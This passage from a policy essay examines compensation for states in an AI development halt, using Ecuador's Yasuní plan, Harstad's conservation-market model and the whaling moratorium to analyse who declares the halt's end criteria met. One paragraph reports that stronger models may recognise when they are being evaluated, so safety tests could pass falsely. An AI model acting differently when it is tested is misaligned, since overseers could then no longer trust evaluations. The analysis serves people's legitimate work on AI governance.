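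Donors had several reasons not to pay. The certificates carried no recognised carbon credits, and other producers could easily have replaced the missing oil. Bucaram and colleagues estimate that the certificates would most likely have raised 109 to 449 million dollars in a carbon market, depending on how heavily buyers discounted them for their flaws. Donors also had grounds for distrust, because oil exploration continued elsewhere in the park, the arrangements for refunds were unclear, and Correa could remain in office only until 2017. Amazon Watch also blames contradictory policies and mismanagement, and counts eleven fundraising deadlines. *The demise of a new conservation and development policy?* (Pellegrini, Arsel and colleagues, 2014) attributes much of the failure to policy makers who didn't resolve tensions in the plan, including its poor fit with existing environmental policy.

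*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) offers an explanation that would apply even to a well-run plan. A buyer who wants a forest left standing has no reason to pay quickly while the owner waits, because the forest is still there. If the owner was certain to be paid soon, it would wait, and then the buyer wouldn't need to pay. If the owner was certain to cut, the buyer would rush to pay, so the owner would hold off. In Harstad's model, the only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with some chance each period that the buyer pays and some chance that the owner cuts.

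A small chance of payment can be enough to keep an owner waiting. Suppose a state could gain 10 billion dollars by resuming training now, or 15 billion if a funder bought it out. At a 3% discount rate, a 6% chance of a buyout would make it worth waiting another year. The funder could get years of restraint without paying, but the state would be increasingly likely to give up waiting. Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900.

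The buyer in this model is more likely to pay when the forest's owner has more to gain from cutting it down, so the owner benefits from raising that gain. A state hoping for compensation would have a similar reason to keep ordering chips and hiring engineers before a halt. Renting restraint year by year, as a compensation fund would, has the same basic weakness as buying it. Renting works better only when the owner has a lot to gain from cutting and the buyer would find it expensive to protect the forest on its own. Both conditions probably hold for foreign data centers.

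Harstad's argument could explain why donors paid so little during the six years Ecuador didn't drill, but donors may simply have valued the park at far less than 3.6 billion dollars. The fundraising figures are consistent with both explanations. Funders of an AI halt would presumably care much more about the outcome, since their own safety would depend on it, so the larger worry would be that they'd wait to pay. Harstad's model also assumes that the buyer can avoid negotiating, and he notes that the parties would agree at once if it couldn't. A treaty that settled the halt and the payments together would therefore remove much of the problem at the start. It could require the first five years of payments to be in escrow before any recipient had to stop training. Ecuador, by contrast, made its promise not to drill before anyone had agreed to pay.

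## Who declares the criteria met when money depends on the answer

For a conditional halt to end as planned, somebody has to declare the end criteria met. If the halt comes with compensation, the same declaration stops the payments. Ending the halt saves the funder money and benefits any recipient paid less than it loses, but a recipient paid more than it loses gains from every extra year of the halt.

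### How payments push the decision

A state may have no wish to leave a halt alone and still have a financial reason to vote for or against ending it for everyone. Call its yearly payment *p* and its current net loss *n*, meaning what the halt costs it that year minus whatever its idle chips and staff earn in other work. One more year of the halt is worth *p* − *n* to the state in money, so the payment gives it no reason to prefer either answer if

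*p* = *n*

The table applies this to the three schedules compared earlier, each worth an illustrative 72 billion dollars on the first day. In this example, the halt has lasted five years, the recipient loses 10 billion dollars a year, and the invented odds are the same as before.

| Schedule (illustrative, billions of dollars) | Expected payments still to come | Expected losses still to come | Effect on the recipient if the halt ends now | Saved by the funder |
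|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling by 20% a year, from 29 | 36 | 115 | Gains 79 | 36 |
| Level at 10 | 115 | 115 | None | 115 |
| Rising by 5% a year, from 4.1 | 158 | 115 | Loses 43 | 158 |

The rising schedule was the best of the three at keeping recipients in the halt, but it gives them a reason to prolong it after the danger has passed. Level payments leave this recipient neutral and only the funder biased. No schedule can remove both biases, because an extra year costs the recipient *n* − *p* and the funder *p*, which always add up to *n*.

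A recipient that compensation leaves neutral may still be a poor judge of when to end the pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that another year of work would settle whether the new safety methods are sound, and that resuming with unsound ones would cost a state 1,000 billion dollars. An uncompensated state losing 10 billion a year to the pause would resume once it put the chance of unsound methods below 1%. A fully compensated state would wait as long as there was any chance at all, because waiting costs it nothing. A state overpaid by 2 billion a year would want to wait even if it was certain the methods were sound. Full compensation therefore suits a vote on whether the criteria are met, but not one on whether the remaining danger justifies the cost of waiting.

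The condition is also hard to meet because *n* changes and only the recipient knows it well. In the earlier example of level payments and losses that grow by 5% a year, the recipient is 2.8 billion dollars short in year five and would like the halt to end. If its loss fell by 20% a year instead, it would be 6.3 billion dollars ahead and would like the halt to continue. Because auditors can't check forgone benefits, a state whose loss is falling could claim that it is growing. The fund would then overpay that state and give it a reason to vote against ending the halt.

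Even if a country's compensation is calculated accurately, the people who vote on whether the criteria are met might still be biased. If the treasury receives the payments while companies bear the losses, a finance minister may want the pause to continue and an industry minister may want it to end.

### Criteria that someone can measure

One way to limit these biases is to tie the decision to a number. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, proposed such thresholds in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in unseen text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical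 probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date and didn't say who would decide when developers had reached the milestone.

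Under this proposal, development stops at a perplexity threshold and may resume when the milestone is reached. An auditor could check whether a model had crossed 0.70, but deciding whether a new monitoring method was a true successor to the old one would take judgment, unless developers first agreed on a test for it.

Perplexity has weaknesses even as a stopping point. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not measure progress made after pretraining, that labs use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. A developer held at a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models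 in other ways.

The problem of comparing labs looks easier to solve. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. For other labs, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and it will probably stay useful longer than an ordinary benchmark. Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that durable benchmarks have become hard to create because AI systems keep matching humans on new tests much sooner than expected.

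No comparable number exists for safety, and a safety test may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI expects stronger models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, so a good result could mean only that the model recognised the test. The parties would also argue over any number before they signed, because a state expecting generous compensation would want a demanding test and a funder would want an easy one.

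### Criteria that someone must judge

The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest rely almost entirely on judgment. They include an alignment research field with a "years-long track record" of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

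These conditions are closer than perplexity to what people need to know before resuming, and harder to satisfy by gaming a score. But a state that profits from the halt could always argue that the record was a year too short, or that too many scientists dissented for a consensus. A funder could argue the opposite. The negotiators could narrow the dispute by fixing the length of the record and listing the problems in advance, though they might list the wrong ones. Anthropic avoids this dispute in its own delay by acting as sole judge, an arrangement rival states wouldn't accept.

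Delay in declaring the criteria met can cost as much as slow research, because payments continue until members agree that the researchers have succeeded. Suppose the chance of agreement is the same each year. If members take two years on average to agree, the illustrative fund's expected bill rises from 72 billion dollars to 87 billion. If they take five, it rises to 106 billion. In the fast case, a five-year average more than triples the expected bill, from 19 billion to 60 billion.

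### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has been arguing for more than three decades about whether its members have met the conditions for lifting its ban on commercial whaling. Governments set up the Commission under a 1946 treaty to conserve whales and so make possible the "orderly development of the whaling industry". In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to impose the ban from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers for members to agree on catch limits, a problem that better science could resolve. Members also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, and better science could not settle that disagreement.

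The ban in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits to zero. It also required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits, but not to adopt any. The Schedule contains the treaty's binding rules, and changing it takes a three-quarters majority, so the zero limits would stay unless most opponents of whaling agreed to lift them.

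The ban was still in place when the 1990 date passed. At a 1992 meeting in Glasgow, members kept the ban until at least the following April, though their compromise seemed to bring a return to whaling closer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). That year they also accepted a draft of the Revised Management Procedure, a method the Commission's scientists had developed for calculating safe catches of baleen whales.

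Norway was already worried that the Commission might meet its own conditions and keep the ban anyway. *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the animal protection newspaper Animal People, quotes a transcript of an October 1993 meeting between Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, and the American vice president, Al Gore. Brundtland said Norway couldn't help design a management scheme and then let someone use "legal loopholes to block acceptance and retain the moratorium". Gore promised to act in good faith.

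In 1994 the International Whaling Commission accepted the scientists' finished procedure, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until the Schedule contained a wider scheme, including inspection and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. Inspection was important because a catch limit does little if whalers can lie about what they catch, and members had learned that the Soviet Union had seriously under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. Adding the scheme to the Schedule, however, would take another three-quarters vote.

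Six years later, the inspection system, the catch arrangements and the change to the Schedule were all still unfinished, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000). In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration calling the ban "no longer necessary", according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*. The declaration needed only a simple majority, which was not enough to change the Schedule. By 2007 the Commission had acknowledged that talks on the scheme were at an impasse.

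A wider compromise on whaling failed in Morocco in 2010. Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota, which it justified as scientific whaling, from 935 whales in 2010 to 200 in 2020. Japan said a main obstacle to the compromise was the demand that it end the Antarctic hunt by a set date, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

Japan tried again in Brazil in 2018. It proposed allowing commercial catch limits only for whale populations that the scientists considered healthy, and requiring only a simple majority for future changes to the Schedule. Supporters argued that the Commission was ignoring its own scientists and treating a temporary stop as permanent. New Zealand replied that the Commission had set catch limits of zero. Costa Rica said many species had barely recovered, the European Union pointed to unresolved differences in counts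 of Antarctic minke whales, and Australia opposed commercial whaling as a matter of policy. Japan lost by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions.

Japan didn't have even half the votes, so the three-quarters rule can't explain that defeat. At the same meeting, members approved catch limits for Indigenous subsistence hunts by 58 votes to 7, so they could reach three-quarters when enough of them accepted the purpose of the hunt. The rule has frustrated both sides. At a later meeting, a proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary fell just short with 74% of the vote, 40 to 14, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*.

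Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. Its withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and it planned to resume commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, according to the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). It also promised to stop hunting in the Antarctic, as VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission* reported. The whaling ban survived Japan's departure, which made some whales safer. An AI pause would be much less likely to survive the departure of a leading developer.

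Compensation did not cause the International Whaling Commission's deadlock over lifting its ban on commercial whaling. It wasn't among the unfinished steps the Commission listed in 1994 and 2000, and members were arguing about inspection, whale numbers and whether anyone should hunt whales for profit. Some had backed the ban to wait for better science, while others wanted whaling to end for good, and no scientific finding could have satisfied both groups. An AI halt could attract a similar coalition, with some members who want superintelligence once it is safe and others who never want it. Before signing, they should settle whether meeting the criteria obliges them to resume development or only to discuss resuming it.

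If the illustrative fund had paid 10 billion dollars a year from 1986 until the scientists' procedure was accepted in 1994, it would have spent 80 billion. Paying until members lifted the ban would have cost 400 billion by 2026, with no foreseeable end date.

### Keeping the money away from the finding

Negotiators could let a technical panel with no say over the budget find whether the criteria are met. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the Executive Council funds and adopts the regular budget, and it appoints and can recall the head of the technical body. Each Council member can also veto that body's decisions. If compensation came out of the same budget, the governments paying it would also control the finding that ended the payments. Members of a separate panel would need fixed terms, because experts who kept their jobs only while the halt lasted would have their own reason to prolong it.

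The whaling scientists completed their procedure, and the Commission never used it. An independent panel is therefore not enough if its finding has no effect. Making the finding binding would fix that but create a worse problem, because a mistaken declaration of safety could be irreversible, while a mistaken refusal would extend the pause by another year or so. A reasonable compromise would be to require both the panel's approval and a vote of the members before resumption. Funders then couldn't end the pause early just to save money, though an overpaid recipient could still block the vote.

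Recusal would bar paid parties from voting, but it would leave the decision to funders, who want the halt to end. If funders also stepped aside, the states with the most at stake might have no vote. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other decide alone when its own companies could resume training. Recusal is more practical for small recipients in a large assembly, and for panel members who own shares in AI companies.

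A completion payment, owed to recipients once members accept that the criteria are met, could offset an overpaid recipient's incentive to prolong the pause. A fixed sum would be a weak incentive because a recipient that delays it loses only the interest. At a 3% discount rate, it would take a completion payment of about 33 billion dollars to offset an overpayment of 1 billion a year. A sum that shrank each year could be smaller. But the payment would reward a declaration of safety whether or not it was true, and recipients already paid less than they lose would have even more reason to vote for one. The fund could hold back part of the money for several years and cancel it if members had to stop training again.

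The strongest financial safeguard would make the funders' cost independent of the finding. If funders promised fixed payments for five years, whether or not the halt ended, they would save nothing by ending it early, but recipients would gain because they would keep the money and also recover their losses. To keep both sides neutral, the funders could put 46 billion dollars, enough for five years, into a trust at the start and give up their claim to whatever remained when the halt ended. The remainder would go to a purpose neither side controls, such as disease research.

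This would cost the funders about 17 billion dollars more than the 29 billion they would expect to pay if unspent money were returned to them. Recipients would be neutral about the declaration only if the trust estimated their losses correctly. Near the end of each five-year term, the funders would again want a quick declaration, because it would spare them the next deposit. The panel could reduce that pressure by reporting shortly after each deposit, when the funders had already paid for the years ahead.
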